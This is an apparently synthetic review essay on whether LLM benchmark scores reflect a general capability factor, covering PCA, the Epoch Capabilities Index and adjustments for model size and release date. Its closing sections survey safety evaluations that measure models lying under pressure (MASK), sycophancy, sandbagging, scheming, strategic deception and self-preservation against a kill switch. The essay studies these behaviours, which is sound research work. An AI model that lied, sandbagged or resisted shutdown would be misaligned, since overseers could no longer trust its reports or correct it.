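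The rules for choosing the number of factors also use different criteria. The Hull method adds factors as long as the improvement in fit justifies the extra complexity. Parallel analysis only requires the next component to be larger than noise. Ilić and Gignac had planned a model with four abilities, but it gave impossible negative variances. Parallel analysis then suggested one factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly, scoring 0.81 on an index where 0.95 is the usual minimum. They settled on a bifactor model, in which every test loads on a general factor and some also load on a narrower one. It fitted acceptably once they allowed extra correlations within three pairs of similar tests.

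Parallel analysis probably missed the second factor because the first was so large. The same could have happened in Zhu's table, where the mean correlation of 0.73 implies that PC1 explains at least 75% of the variance.

Kaiser's rule errs in the other direction. With 60 models and 44 tasks, pure noise would give a largest eigenvalue of about 3.4, so an eigenvalue slightly above 1 is no evidence of a skill. Maimon and colleagues showed that their factors are stable in some respects, since removing 30% of the models at random rotated them by less than 14 degrees. But extracting six or seven factors instead of eight rotated them by 43 to 60 degrees. They take this as a sign that six or seven are too few, but it also means that what each factor represents depends on the number of factors, which Kaiser's rule helped to set. One of the eight, "social and ethical judgment", has no loading above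 0.38, so it explains at most 14% of the variance in any task. Its second-highest loading is on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

Percentages of explained variance aren't always comparable. Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024), in *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, tested models on eight tasks in Danish and reported that one principal component explains 75% of the variance and one factor explains 95%. If a one-factor model fits, its factor can't explain more of the total variance than PC1 does, so the 95% is probably a share of the variance that the tasks have in common.

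A few unusual models can create a factor. In the factor scores that Burnell and colleagues published for each model, two versions of one OpenAI model, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, account for 78% of the variance in the reasoning scores. One small OpenAI model accounts for 56% of the variance in the language modelling scores. The "reasoning" factor therefore mostly separates two closely related models from the other 27. Burnell and colleagues point out that these two were the largest instruction-trained models in the sample, so "large-scale instruction training" would describe the factor about as well.

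They acknowledged their model's poor fit and the small sample, and repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method better suited to small samples. This gave nearly the same three factors, but it used the same 29 models, so it couldn't show whether the reasoning factor would still appear without those two.

The choice of tests also affects the results. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests consist of questions from MMLU, and their three knowledge tests correlate with one another at 0.98 to 0.99. Ilić and Gignac accept that the narrow range of tests may have inflated the general factor, and they leave open whether it reflects intelligence or learned achievement. Burnell and colleagues' language modelling factor has high loadings on four tests. At least three of these measure how well a model predicts the next token, on the same scale, and this shared format may explain some of their correlation.

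The smaller components are especially hard to name. If every test loads positively on PC1, every later component must have both positive and negative loadings, because it is perpendicular to PC1. A later component therefore contrasts some tests with others, and a weak model can score higher on it than a strong one. Ruan and colleagues call PC2 "reasoning capability" because it emphasises mathematics and programming, which they measure with GSM8K (school maths problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). In Krakauer's table, those two tests lie at the opposite end of PC2 from harder mathematics and graduate-level science questions, which he calls reasoning.

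Missing scores affect which models enter the analysis. Ruan and colleagues were missing less than 1% of their scores and filled them in using PCA, which can have changed the result very little. Krakauer collected 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but only 42% of the cells had a score, and just 19 models had all five scores needed for the main analysis. The gaps depend on when a model came out, because developers stop running old tests on new models, and new tests don't exist when old models are released. Keeping only models with all the required scores therefore selects a middle period, here July 2023 to about the start of 2025, when scores were rising quickly.

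### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The research group Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between benchmarks in a set where every pair had at least five models in common. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. This small difference is good evidence for a broad common dimension. Individual correlations are less reliable, since two unrelated rankings of five models correlate at 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Like Krakauer, Epoch warns that mixing models from different years raises the correlations.

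Epoch takes these correlations as support for summarising a model's performance in one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who gave each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. On the paper's original scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. For an imaginary benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, the formula predicts scores of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5.

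Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, minimising the squared errors plus a small penalty on extreme values. The predictions stay the same if every capability and difficulty increases by the same amount, or if they all double and the slopes halve. To fix the scale, they set the WinoGrande benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

PCA needs a complete table of scores, whereas the formula can be fitted to whatever scores exist. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which is 19% of the possible combinations. The formula can still compare two models that share no benchmark, by using other models scored on benchmarks from both sets. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

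The other difference is that PCA treats the relation between a component and a score as a straight line rather than a curve, which can produce a second component when there is only one ability. Suppose models' capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. On an easy test, scores rise from 0% to 100% over the lower half of this range and then stay at 100%. On a hard test, scores stay at 0% over the lower half and then rise to 100%. Capability completely determines both scores, but they correlate at only 0.6. PC1 explains 80% of the variance, and PC2, which contrasts the easy test with the hard one, explains 20%. Krakauer's second component contrasts two easier tests with two harder ones, so part of it could have arisen this way.

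The index's formula assumes that one dimension is enough, so the index doesn't test whether it is. Ho and colleagues say that the assumption is false and that they adopted it for simplicity. On average, the fitted curves account for 71% of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Among the largest errors, Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Gemini models do the reverse. Epoch has separately looked at a similar Claude-specific pattern, which it calls "Claudiness", and now also publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics.

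The 71% and 81% measure how well the curves fit the scores they were drawn from, so they are weak evidence about prediction. Time horizons provide better evidence. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line predicting the logarithm of the time horizon from the capability index on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variance. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accounted for 75% on its own, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Six single benchmarks did better than the index, but on at most 13 models each.

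Ruan and colleagues tested prediction more thoroughly. They fitted their curves on 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones on tasks outside the original benchmarks, including some on which performance seems to jump suddenly as models grow. Their components predicted these scores much more accurately than the amount of training computation did. In May 2024 they also published the fitted curves, which extrapolated well to models released over the next four months. These results are strong evidence that a few numbers capture most of what benchmarks can predict, but weaker evidence that a single number does, because Ruan and colleagues used three components, which gave the best results in most of their experiments.

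An index could predict just as well under Thomson's model, so good prediction doesn't require the general factor to be one ability inside the models.

### Four axes and human baselines

A single scale fails more obviously when people are included than when only models are compared. Most people score almost perfectly on certain visual and abstract puzzles but close to chance on graduate-level science questions. Many models do the opposite, so no single ranking of people and models can be right for both kinds of test.

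In September 2026, an extension of the index replaced the single capability with four. It also added nine groups of people as test-takers, from the average person to committees of experts. If θ₁ to θ₄ are the test-taker's abilities, a₁ to a₄ are the benchmark's loadings, d is its difficulty and g is the score expected from guessing, the predicted score is

g + (1 − g)σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

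No loading can be negative, so greater ability never lowers a score, and strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The researchers named the axes after the benchmarks most closely aligned with them:

- fluid intelligence, from abstract puzzles
- scientific knowledge and reasoning
- agentic capabilities, from long tasks such as software projects
- legacy question answering, from older benchmarks

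The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than the single index, improving a standard measure of predictive fit by about 1,000 points, with an uncertainty of 33. It also showed that how the best models compared with humans depended on the ability, which can't be seen from a single number. The best models were above every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning. On fluid intelligence they were probably above the average person but below experts, and on agentic capabilities they were roughly level with skilled generalists.

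But the data alone did not determine the axes. Only 6% of the table was filled in, about six scores per test-taker, and repeating the analysis gave different sets of axes. The runs agreed only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new models in a family tend to improve on older ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence.

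The fourth axis is probably an artefact of missing scores. The benchmarks that define it most clearly have no results for models released after mid-2024, so people's lead on this axis is only over older models. "Tests that developers stopped using" might be a better name than "legacy question answering", which sounds like a skill.

### Rating what each task demands

In the extension, adding nine groups of people made it much harder to describe the scores with one dimension, although the models had not changed. This illustrates a deeper objection to the whole approach. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) argue in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that factors depend strongly on which systems and benchmarks the researcher includes. In a later essay, the ADeLe Team, which developed the alternative proposed in that paper, explains that if all the models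 in a sample have an ability, or none do, it produces no factor because the models don't differ in it. For example, a factor analysis of recent models might find no factor for writing grammatical English, even though most benchmarks require it.

The team argues that human abilities are a more stable subject because their structure changes little over time and psychologists have spent decades assembling diverse tests. It attributes the conflicting numbers of factors found in language models mainly to changing populations and narrow sets of benchmarks. This plausibly explains much of the disagreement, and the two davinci models are a clear example, but the differences in rotation and retention rules would remain even if everyone analysed the same table.

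The same essay criticises the Epoch Capabilities Index because its scale shifts as models and benchmarks are added. This is partly a criticism of the assumption that capability is one-dimensional. If a single capability determined every score through the logistic formula, adding benchmarks would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't systematically change the distances between models. Refitting the index on different sets of benchmarks would therefore help test whether one number is enough.

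Zhou and colleagues instead start with the tasks. They wrote rubrics for 18 demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences, and understanding other people's beliefs. Each rubric runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with worked examples at each level. A language model then used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. To profile a new model, a researcher plots its success rate against the level of each demand. This doesn't require scores from any other model.

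In a simple version of the resulting prediction, a model with ability levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales should fail a question that demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. Its second ability is too low, and its surplus on the third doesn't help. This differs from a general factor because in PCA, and in the four-axis extension, a surplus in one area can offset a deficit in another.

Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on the demand levels to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Across 15 models, its AUROC was 0.78 to 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks and 0.73 to 0.85 on questions from tasks it hadn't seen. On unfamiliar tasks, it did better than classifiers that used the question text directly. A benchmark average can't be used to predict which questions a model will get right, because it is the same for every question.

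The rubrics also cast doubt on how researchers name factors. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks are supposed to measure with the abilities their questions require. For each benchmark, it calculated the share of the listed abilities that were both claimed and measured. The highest share was 40%, and nine of the 14 benchmarks scored zero. A researcher who names a factor after the stated purpose of its highest-loading tests may repeat the benchmark designers' mistakes.

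The method also depends on human choices, because the researchers decided which 18 demands to rate. They say the initial choice of categories matters little as long as one then checks which of them predict performance. That makes the method more practical, but it weakens any claim that these particular 18 abilities are the ones models have. If several sets of categories predict performance about equally well, we can't tell from their predictions which set is right.

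Rating the demands of tasks doesn't settle whether abilities go together. A large general factor is compatible with uneven performance, although Zhou and colleagues consider it inconsistent to say that models have only one to three underlying abilities while also calling their performance "jagged", or uneven across tasks. If PC1 explains 80% of the variance in a test, two models with the same PC1 score will typically still differ on that test by about 0.6 standard deviations. Rating the demands does measure each ability better, and a researcher could then correlate the 18 abilities across many models to see whether a general factor appears. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that such a factor wouldn't explain all the differences between models. In their 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on model size, while training models to reason step by step improved logical and quantitative reasoning.

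## Is the general factor ability, model size or release date?

Larger language models tend to do better on most benchmarks, and so do newer ones. Either trend would make benchmark scores correlate, so the general factor in a score table might measure size or release date rather than ability. Three studies tested this by removing the part of each benchmark's scores that size or date predicts, then repeating the analysis. In all three, the general factor shrank but didn't disappear.

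### Adjusting for size

The largest of the three studies is by Kearns, who analysed 4,395 open models from a public leaderboard, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. His 19 tests are subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. In a factor analysis with five factors, one factor explained 72% of the shared variance and had the largest loading on 15 of the 19 subtasks. The logarithm of model size accounted for 47.4% of the variance in the models' scores on this factor. Kearns concludes that the factor is a proxy for size and calls it "illusory".

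He also adjusted for size directly, by fitting an S-shaped curve that predicts each subtask's scores from log size. Size accounted for 12% to 52% of the variance, depending on the subtask. After the adjustment, the average rank correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% to 49% of the variance across the 19 subtasks.

These numbers fit a simple model in which one hidden variable produces all the correlations, and log size correlates with it at 0.69, the square root of 0.474. Each subtask would then correlate at 0.8 with the hidden variable and at 0.55 with size. The partial correlation between subtasks would be 0.48, as Kearns found. The hidden variable can't be parameter count itself, but it could be ability or a broader kind of scale, such as total training computation, which parameter count measures only roughly.

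### The structured capabilities model

Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, builds size into the factor analysis. For a model with n parameters,

f = w log n + u and x = Lf + e

Here f holds the model's capabilities, w sets how much each capability grows with size, and u is the part of each capability that size doesn't explain. As in ordinary factor analysis, L holds the loadings and e holds the errors specific to each subtask. Size can therefore affect the scores x only through the capabilities.

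Kearns doesn't use raw percentages for x. If B is a model's score on a subtask and c is the score expected from guessing, x is, apart from scaling,

log((B − c)/(1 − B))

This logit transform turns an S-shaped relation between capability and score into a straight line, which a linear factor model can describe.

The structured model has no dominant factor. Its three largest factors explain 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, and Kearns takes this as evidence that the 72% factor was an artifact of leaving out size. But he also fitted a version with the logit transform and no size term, and its three largest factors explain 41%, 37% and 14%, so the split must come from the transform rather than the size term.

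A general factor may still underlie the three factors. Kearns let them correlate, and log size accounts for 38% to 55% of the variance in each, so they could easily have a lot in common.

The transform also magnifies noise near the guessing rate. On a subtask with two options, an increase in accuracy from 51% to 54% raises x by 1.45, slightly more than an increase from 75% to 90%. Three points is about one standard error on 250 questions, so much of the variation among weak models on such subtasks could be luck.

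Adding size improved two statistics that reward fit and penalise complexity, but this mostly confirms that size predicts scores. Chi-squared, a measure of misfit, is more informative. It rose from 1,547 to 2,127 when Kearns added size to the logit version, because the structured model has to reproduce the relation between size and 19 subtasks with only five coefficients, one per factor. If size affected scores only through the factors, chi-squared should have risen by about 14, so some subtasks depend on size in ways that the factors miss. But even small departures from that pattern produce a large rise with 4,395 models, and the overall fit stayed good, so most of the effect of size probably does pass through the factors.

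Kearns also tested whether the capabilities from his structured model predict scores on a left-out subtask better than principal components do. He fitted each prediction on the lowest 80% of scores and tested it on the top 20%. The mean squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for PCA and 3.561 for size alone. The gain over PCA is not statistically significant (p = 0.637). His test ignores the pairing of errors by subtask, but a paired test on his published figures still gives a p-value of about 0.18. One subtask, on the timing of events, accounts for 70% of the gap between the structured model and PCA. Even a significant gain wouldn't have shown that the size term helped, because the structured model also differs from PCA in using factor analysis and transformed scores.

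Other researchers have treated size as a cause of skill too. *Sloth* (2024) modelled skills as a function of computing resources before Kearns did. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, add a term for the model family, such as Llama 3:

θ = α + β′z

Here θ represents a model's skills, z represents observable features such as its size and amount of training data, and α is the same for every model in a family. Cai and colleagues interpret α as the family's efficiency in turning resources into skill. Models in one family usually have similar designs and training data, so comparing them gives a cleaner estimate of the effect of size than comparing models from different developers.

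### Adjusting for release date

Developers of leading models mostly keep parameter counts secret, so studies of these models tend to adjust for release date instead. Krakauer fitted a straight-line trend over time to each of five benchmarks, using 19 models. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. After he removed the trends, the correlations between benchmarks were all still positive, averaging 0.71, and PC1's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. He gives the average correlation before adjustment as 0.82, but that seems to be the figure for a different set of eight benchmarks. For the five benchmarks, a PC1 with 90% of the variance and nearly equal loadings implies an average correlation of about 0.87.

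Zhu studied newer models, using a leaderboard snapshot from July 2026. It had scores on all 12 benchmarks for 96 configurations, each consisting of one model at one reasoning setting. PC1 explained 79.4% of the total variance. To adjust for release date, Zhu used a different measure, the first factor's share of the common variance in a three-factor solution. Release date accounted for 50.5% of the variance in this factor's scores, and removing the date trend from every benchmark lowered the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%.

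The 95% interval for that 14.9-point drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so the true drop could easily be zero or twice as large. The estimate also fell just short of the 15-point threshold that Zhu had set in advance, and he reports the test as failed. He admits that he based the threshold on a misreading of Kearns, in which controlling for size had lowered the dominant factor's share from 72% to 41%. When the analysis used one row per model instead of one per configuration, the drop was 24.1 points.

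| Study | Adjusted for | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Size | Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Kearns | Size | First eigenvalue, share of total variance | 62% | 49% |
| Krakauer | Date | PC1, share of total variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu, 96 configurations | Date | First factor, share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Zhu, 89 models | Date | First factor, share of common variance | 90.2% | 66.1% |

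Zhu's measure is hard to interpret because it depends on the other two factors as well as the first. On 58 configurations with known training computation, adjusting for date lowered the first factor's share by 16.5 points, but adjusting for both date and computation lowered it by only 9.3. Zhu's suggestion that the two predictors split the variance they share can't be the reason, because adjusting for both removes at least as much variance from every benchmark as adjusting for date alone. The smaller factors probably shrank too, which partly restored the first factor's share.

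The 74.5% share probably also understates how dominant the general factor is. The sum of squared loadings is 7.79 for the first factor and 2.34 for the second. But the second eigenvalue of the whole correlation matrix is only 0.91, so no direction perpendicular to PC1 has more variance than that, and the second factor must contain some of the general variance. If the first factor pointed along the main direction of common variance, its share would be at least about 83%.

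The logit transform raised the first factor's share in Zhu's data to 91.8%, but split the dominant factor in Kearns's data. The increase would be expected if S-shaped score curves had created a spurious extra dimension, which is more likely because several of Zhu's benchmarks are so hard that most models score near zero. But the two studies' shares are not directly comparable. Zhu calculated his before rotating the factors, while Kearns seems to have calculated his after rotation, judging by the clusters of loadings in his results. Rotation tends to spread a general factor across several others.

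### Do economic benchmarks measure something else?

Zhu mainly asked whether four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks with several steps and tools, measure anything that the other eight don't. One of his two tests, the structural test, looked for a factor specific to the economic benchmarks after adjusting for date. It didn't find one, because parallel analysis kept only one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks had loadings of at least 0.50 on the same one, but a benchmark of broad knowledge also loaded on it at 0.69.

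The predictive test leaves out one benchmark and predicts it from the other 11, using either their plain average or their three factors. Zhu re-estimated the factors without the models whose scores he was predicting. With ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks coefficients to limit overfitting, the average explained 77.1% of the variance in the economic benchmarks and the three factors explained 80.8%. The mean squared error was 0.037 lower with the factors than with the average (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055).

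The tests disagree because parallel analysis needs a much larger effect than the predictive test. With 96 rows and 12 columns, it detects a second component only if the second eigenvalue exceeds 1.57. Suppose the four economic benchmarks correlate at 0.85 with one another, as do the other eight, and the correlation between the groups is 0.75. The second eigenvalue is then only 0.68, so parallel analysis would miss the distinct economic group. The predictive test would detect it, because the average of the other 11 benchmarks accounts for 73% of the variance in an economic benchmark, while separate averages for the two groups account for 81%.

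Zhu therefore recommends that designers of a new benchmark run both tests. In his protocol, a benchmark that passes both adds a new construct. One that passes only the predictive test shares with the other benchmarks some structure that a single index misses, and one that passes neither just measures general progress again. The protocol is better than parallel analysis alone, but passing the predictive test doesn't make a benchmark distinctive. In Zhu's own data, the three factors improved predictions of the other eight benchmarks by slightly more, 0.048 on average.

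Some of the improvement may not require a second dimension. A plain average weights every benchmark equally, whereas a regression on three factors can give more weight to the most reliable ones. Scores from a one-factor model would be a fairer baseline. The 12 benchmarks also include two versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, and two from the τ-Bench family of customer-service tasks. The three factors may help partly by giving more weight to a benchmark similar to the missing one. Zhu acknowledges that leaving out all four economic benchmarks at once would be a sharper test.

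The result also depends on the prediction method. With two methods based on decision trees, the three factors predicted less accurately than the average did, raising the mean squared error by 0.18 and 0.23. These methods were less accurate than ridge regression even with the average as their only input, and 96 rows is a small sample for them. The reversal is therefore only modest evidence against the extra dimensions.

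Surprisingly, the first factor alone accounted for only 11.0% of the variance in the economic benchmarks, far less than the average did. This happened because of how Zhu calculated the factor scores for the predictions. He used a rotation that lets the factors correlate, then a scoring formula meant for uncorrelated factors. When factors correlate, that formula gives roughly the part of each factor that the others don't predict. Suppose two factors correlate at 0.7 and a benchmark is simply their sum. The first factor accounts for 85% of the variance in the benchmark, but the part of it that the second factor doesn't predict accounts for only 15%, because most of the general ability has been removed. The problem hardly affects the three-factor result, because a regression on all three scores can recover the missing part.

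### "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies PCA to scores on benchmarks created since 2023. PC1 explains about half the variance, and its listed weights are all positive and fairly similar. The second component is borderline significant under parallel analysis. Its largest positive weights are on tests of agents that work in offices, operate computers or play a factory-building game, and its largest negative weights are on two visual tests and a set of very hard mathematics problems.

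The author couldn't find a good name for this pattern until a colleague said, "it's Claude". The five models with the highest scores on the component are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest are all OpenAI models. Because the sign of a component is arbitrary, "OpenAI-ness" would describe it about as well. The models at both ends date from 2024 and 2025, so the contrast may not apply to newer models.

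Filling in missing scores may also make the second component look more significant than it is. Epoch AI estimated them from the five most similar models, which tends to strengthen the patterns in the known scores. Parallel analysis would account for this only if the random tables had the same gaps, filled in the same way.

The post offers two explanations for the large first component. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate and each must be developed separately, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Both explanations predict roughly the same benchmark scores.

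Epoch AI considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. But the deep explanation is also compatible with some specialisation, as long as most of the differences between models come from the general ability. Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no developer has trained for, then checking whether it correlates with PC1. A correlation would be better evidence for the deep explanation. However, outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model.

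### What adjustment can settle

Benchmark scores were still correlated after adjustment for parameter count or a linear date trend, so neither can fully explain the correlations. It remains unclear how much of the general factor is ability, because size and date may be causes of ability as well as confounds. For example, newer models benefit from better data and training methods, so, as Zhu points out, adjusting for date removes some variance that reflects real progress.

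The correlations that remain after adjusting for release date don't show whether the deep or the contingent explanation is right either. Suppose abilities are separate and all developers improve them over time, but some have larger budgets. Adjusting for date removes the shared progress, but the developers with more money will still be ahead on most tests, so scores will correlate even among models released in the same month.

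Whether to adjust for release date therefore depends on how the correlations will be used. Someone choosing between models released at about the same time should use the date-adjusted correlations, because the general trend over time doesn't help distinguish them. Someone predicting how next year's models will do on a range of tests should use the unadjusted correlations, because the trend is part of what they want to predict.

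Testing whether size acts through ability requires comparing models of different sizes that have the same general score. If size matters only because it makes models more able, it shouldn't predict these models' scores on any particular test. Kearns's chi-squared result comes close to this check, but it uses five factors rather than one, which makes the check easier to pass.

A developer could separate the deep and contingent explanations by training copies of one model on different skills, such as coding or mathematics, and then testing every copy on all the skills. The copies would have the same size, release date and amount of training computation. If training on coding alone also raised scores in unrelated subjects, that would support the deep explanation. If each copy improved only at the skill it was trained on, that would support the contingent explanation, that the general factor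 in benchmark scores comes more from developers working on many skills at once.

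## Do safety and alignment evaluations measure anything beyond capability?

More capable models score higher on most benchmarks, including many that are supposed to measure safety. A developer can therefore seem to make progress on safety just by training a larger model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses the first principal component of models' scores on capability benchmarks to identify safety benchmarks that allow this.

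### The capabilities score

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, standardised the scores for each benchmark and ran PCA. A model's position on PC1 is its capabilities score. PC1 explained 70.8% of the variance. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.675, which means that weighting them all equally would explain 70.2%, so the capabilities score is close to a plain average of the 12 standardised scores.

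They then oriented every safety benchmark so that higher scores mean safer, and calculated each one's rank correlation with the capabilities score. They treated correlations below 0.40 as low.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
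| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.62 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round refusals | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

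QuALITY is in the table because researchers use it to study how people could supervise models that know more than they do. Around half the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability.

The models are now long out of date and ranged from one with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B. This wide range tends to raise the correlations, because the weakest models score poorly on any test that requires careful reading.

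BBQ tests social bias with two kinds of question. The first kind gives enough information to answer. The second doesn't, so a confident answer suggests a stereotype. Accuracy on the first kind correlated at 0.77 with the capabilities score, and performance on the second at −0.37. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that models' ranking by BBQ accuracy still resembles their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than their rankings on other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report for a new commercial model.

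### When a correlation counts against a benchmark

Ren and colleagues take a high correlation with capability as a sign that a benchmark probably measures capability instead of a separate safety property. The correlation alone doesn't establish this, because greater capability can itself make a model safer. Experienced surgeons may lose fewer patients, but the death rate among a surgeon's patients is still a measure of patient safety. Similarly, a model that knows more about drug interactions can give safer medical advice.

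They also make a more modest and sounder argument. If a benchmark captures a real safety property that improves with capability, that property will probably improve as developers build stronger models, so safety researchers should work on something else. This argument concerns research priorities, and it holds whatever the benchmark measures.

The sign of a benchmark's correlation with capability matters for safetywashing, but not for what the benchmark measures. Ren and colleagues describe the correlations for ethical behaviour as low, including the −0.67 for sycophancy, which is larger in magnitude than Chatbot Arena's 0.62. WMDP is the extreme case because it tests knowledge of hazardous subjects and gives lower scores for more correct answers. A developer can't improve the score by training a stronger model, but the score measures little besides general knowledge. Desai and colleagues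 avoid this problem by using absolute correlations when they test whether a benchmark measures the wrong concept.

Capability may also explain part of the sycophancy result. A model has to work out what the user wants to hear before it can repeat it, and some of the weakest models may have seemed less sycophantic because they failed at that step.

The argument against a benchmark is much stronger when something besides the correlation explains why it tracks capability. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, provides a good example. If p is the share of answers that are correct when the model's confidence is c, the Brier score is the average of

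(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

and lower is better. Only the first term measures calibration. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence. Its calibration is perfect, but its Brier score is 0.24. A second model is right 90% of the time and always reports 99% confidence. It is overconfident, yet its Brier score is 0.098. Among the chat models, the Brier score correlated at 0.955 with accuracy, while a measure based on the first term alone correlated at 0.20.

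Most safety benchmarks have no such formula. A correlation of 0.8 with capability leaves 36% of the variance in scores unexplained, which could be a safety property or noise. If it is a safety property, it should predict how equally capable models score on other safety tests.

A low correlation with capability doesn't validate a benchmark either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, because random scores would also be uncorrelated with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose harmful tools under pressure, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and Chatbot Arena ratings. The benchmark is therefore unlikely to be just another capability test, but we would need other evidence to show that it measures safety.

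### Separating honesty from knowledge

TruthfulQA gives a model credit for correct answers, so it can't distinguish a model that lies from one that is mistaken. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by asking a model about a claim neutrally and also putting it in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as writing a press release. The model is accurate if its neutral answer matches the truth, and it lies if what it says in the other situation contradicts its neutral answer.

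They establish B by asking the neutral question three times, plus two related questions for yes-no claims. A judge model converts each reply into a position on the claim. If the answers conflict, the model counts as having no belief and therefore can't lie. The final verdicts agreed with hand labelling in 86.4% of 150 examples.

Across 27 models tested on MASK, training compute correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. This is strong evidence that the honesty score doesn't simply measure knowledge. It is weaker evidence that scale makes models less honest, because the score is 1 minus the share of lies. Evasive replies and missing beliefs therefore count as honest, and larger models have consistent beliefs more often. For example, if a small model has consistent beliefs on half the claims and a large model on 90%, and each lies on 40% of the claims where it has a belief, their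 honesty scores are 0.80 and 0.64 despite their equal tendency to lie when they have a belief.

A commenter on the forum announcement of *The MASK Benchmark* tried a score that excludes evasive cases and compares honest replies with lies. With this score, the correlation between accuracy and honesty weakened from −0.72 to −0.57, so the scoring rule seems to explain some of the relationship but not most of it.

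The choice of models matters more. *smarter models lie less*, a forum post, found that the original honesty scores from the MASK leaderboard correlate positively with capability: 0.52 with a set of abstract puzzles (26 models), 0.47 with a regularly updated mixture of tests (24 models) and 0.15 with a set of very hard expert questions (28 models). The scoring rule is the same, so the change from a negative to a positive correlation must come from the different models or from measuring capability by test scores instead of computation. Honesty and capability may have no fixed relationship, since developers can put more effort into honesty for some models than for others.

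### A general alignment factor

MASK isolates one property, whereas Petrova and Burden measured 37 behaviours and tested whether they correlate. They used 904 scenarios in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, scheming and corrigibility (accepting human correction). In one scenario, a user wants help with the pitch for a business that spends $150 to attract each customer and earns $60 from each. If the model objects, the user points out that Uber lost money for years, then mentions raising $2 million for an earlier company. A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 5.

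Across Petrova and Burden's 24 models, 95.3% of the correlations between behaviours were positive, and PC1 explained 60.2% of the variance, compared with 7.8% for PC2. Of the 37 behaviours, 36 loaded positively on PC1, with loadings from 0.232 for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) to 0.963 for strategic deception. Petrova and Burden conclude that alignment behaves as a unified construct, much like general intelligence in people.

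The exception was self-preservation, with a loading of −0.113. They interpret this to mean that models with high general scores show less self-preservation. But their rubric gives a model 5 for supporting a kill switch and 1 for arguing against it, so a negative loading means that models with high general scores show slightly more self-preservation.

In either case, the loading is too small to support their suggestion that self-preservation is in tension with general alignment. With this loading, PC1 accounts for about 1% of the variance in self-preservation scores, and with 24 models a correlation must reach about 0.40 in magnitude to be distinguishable from zero. The safer conclusion is that a model's general score gives little information about how it will respond to being shut down.

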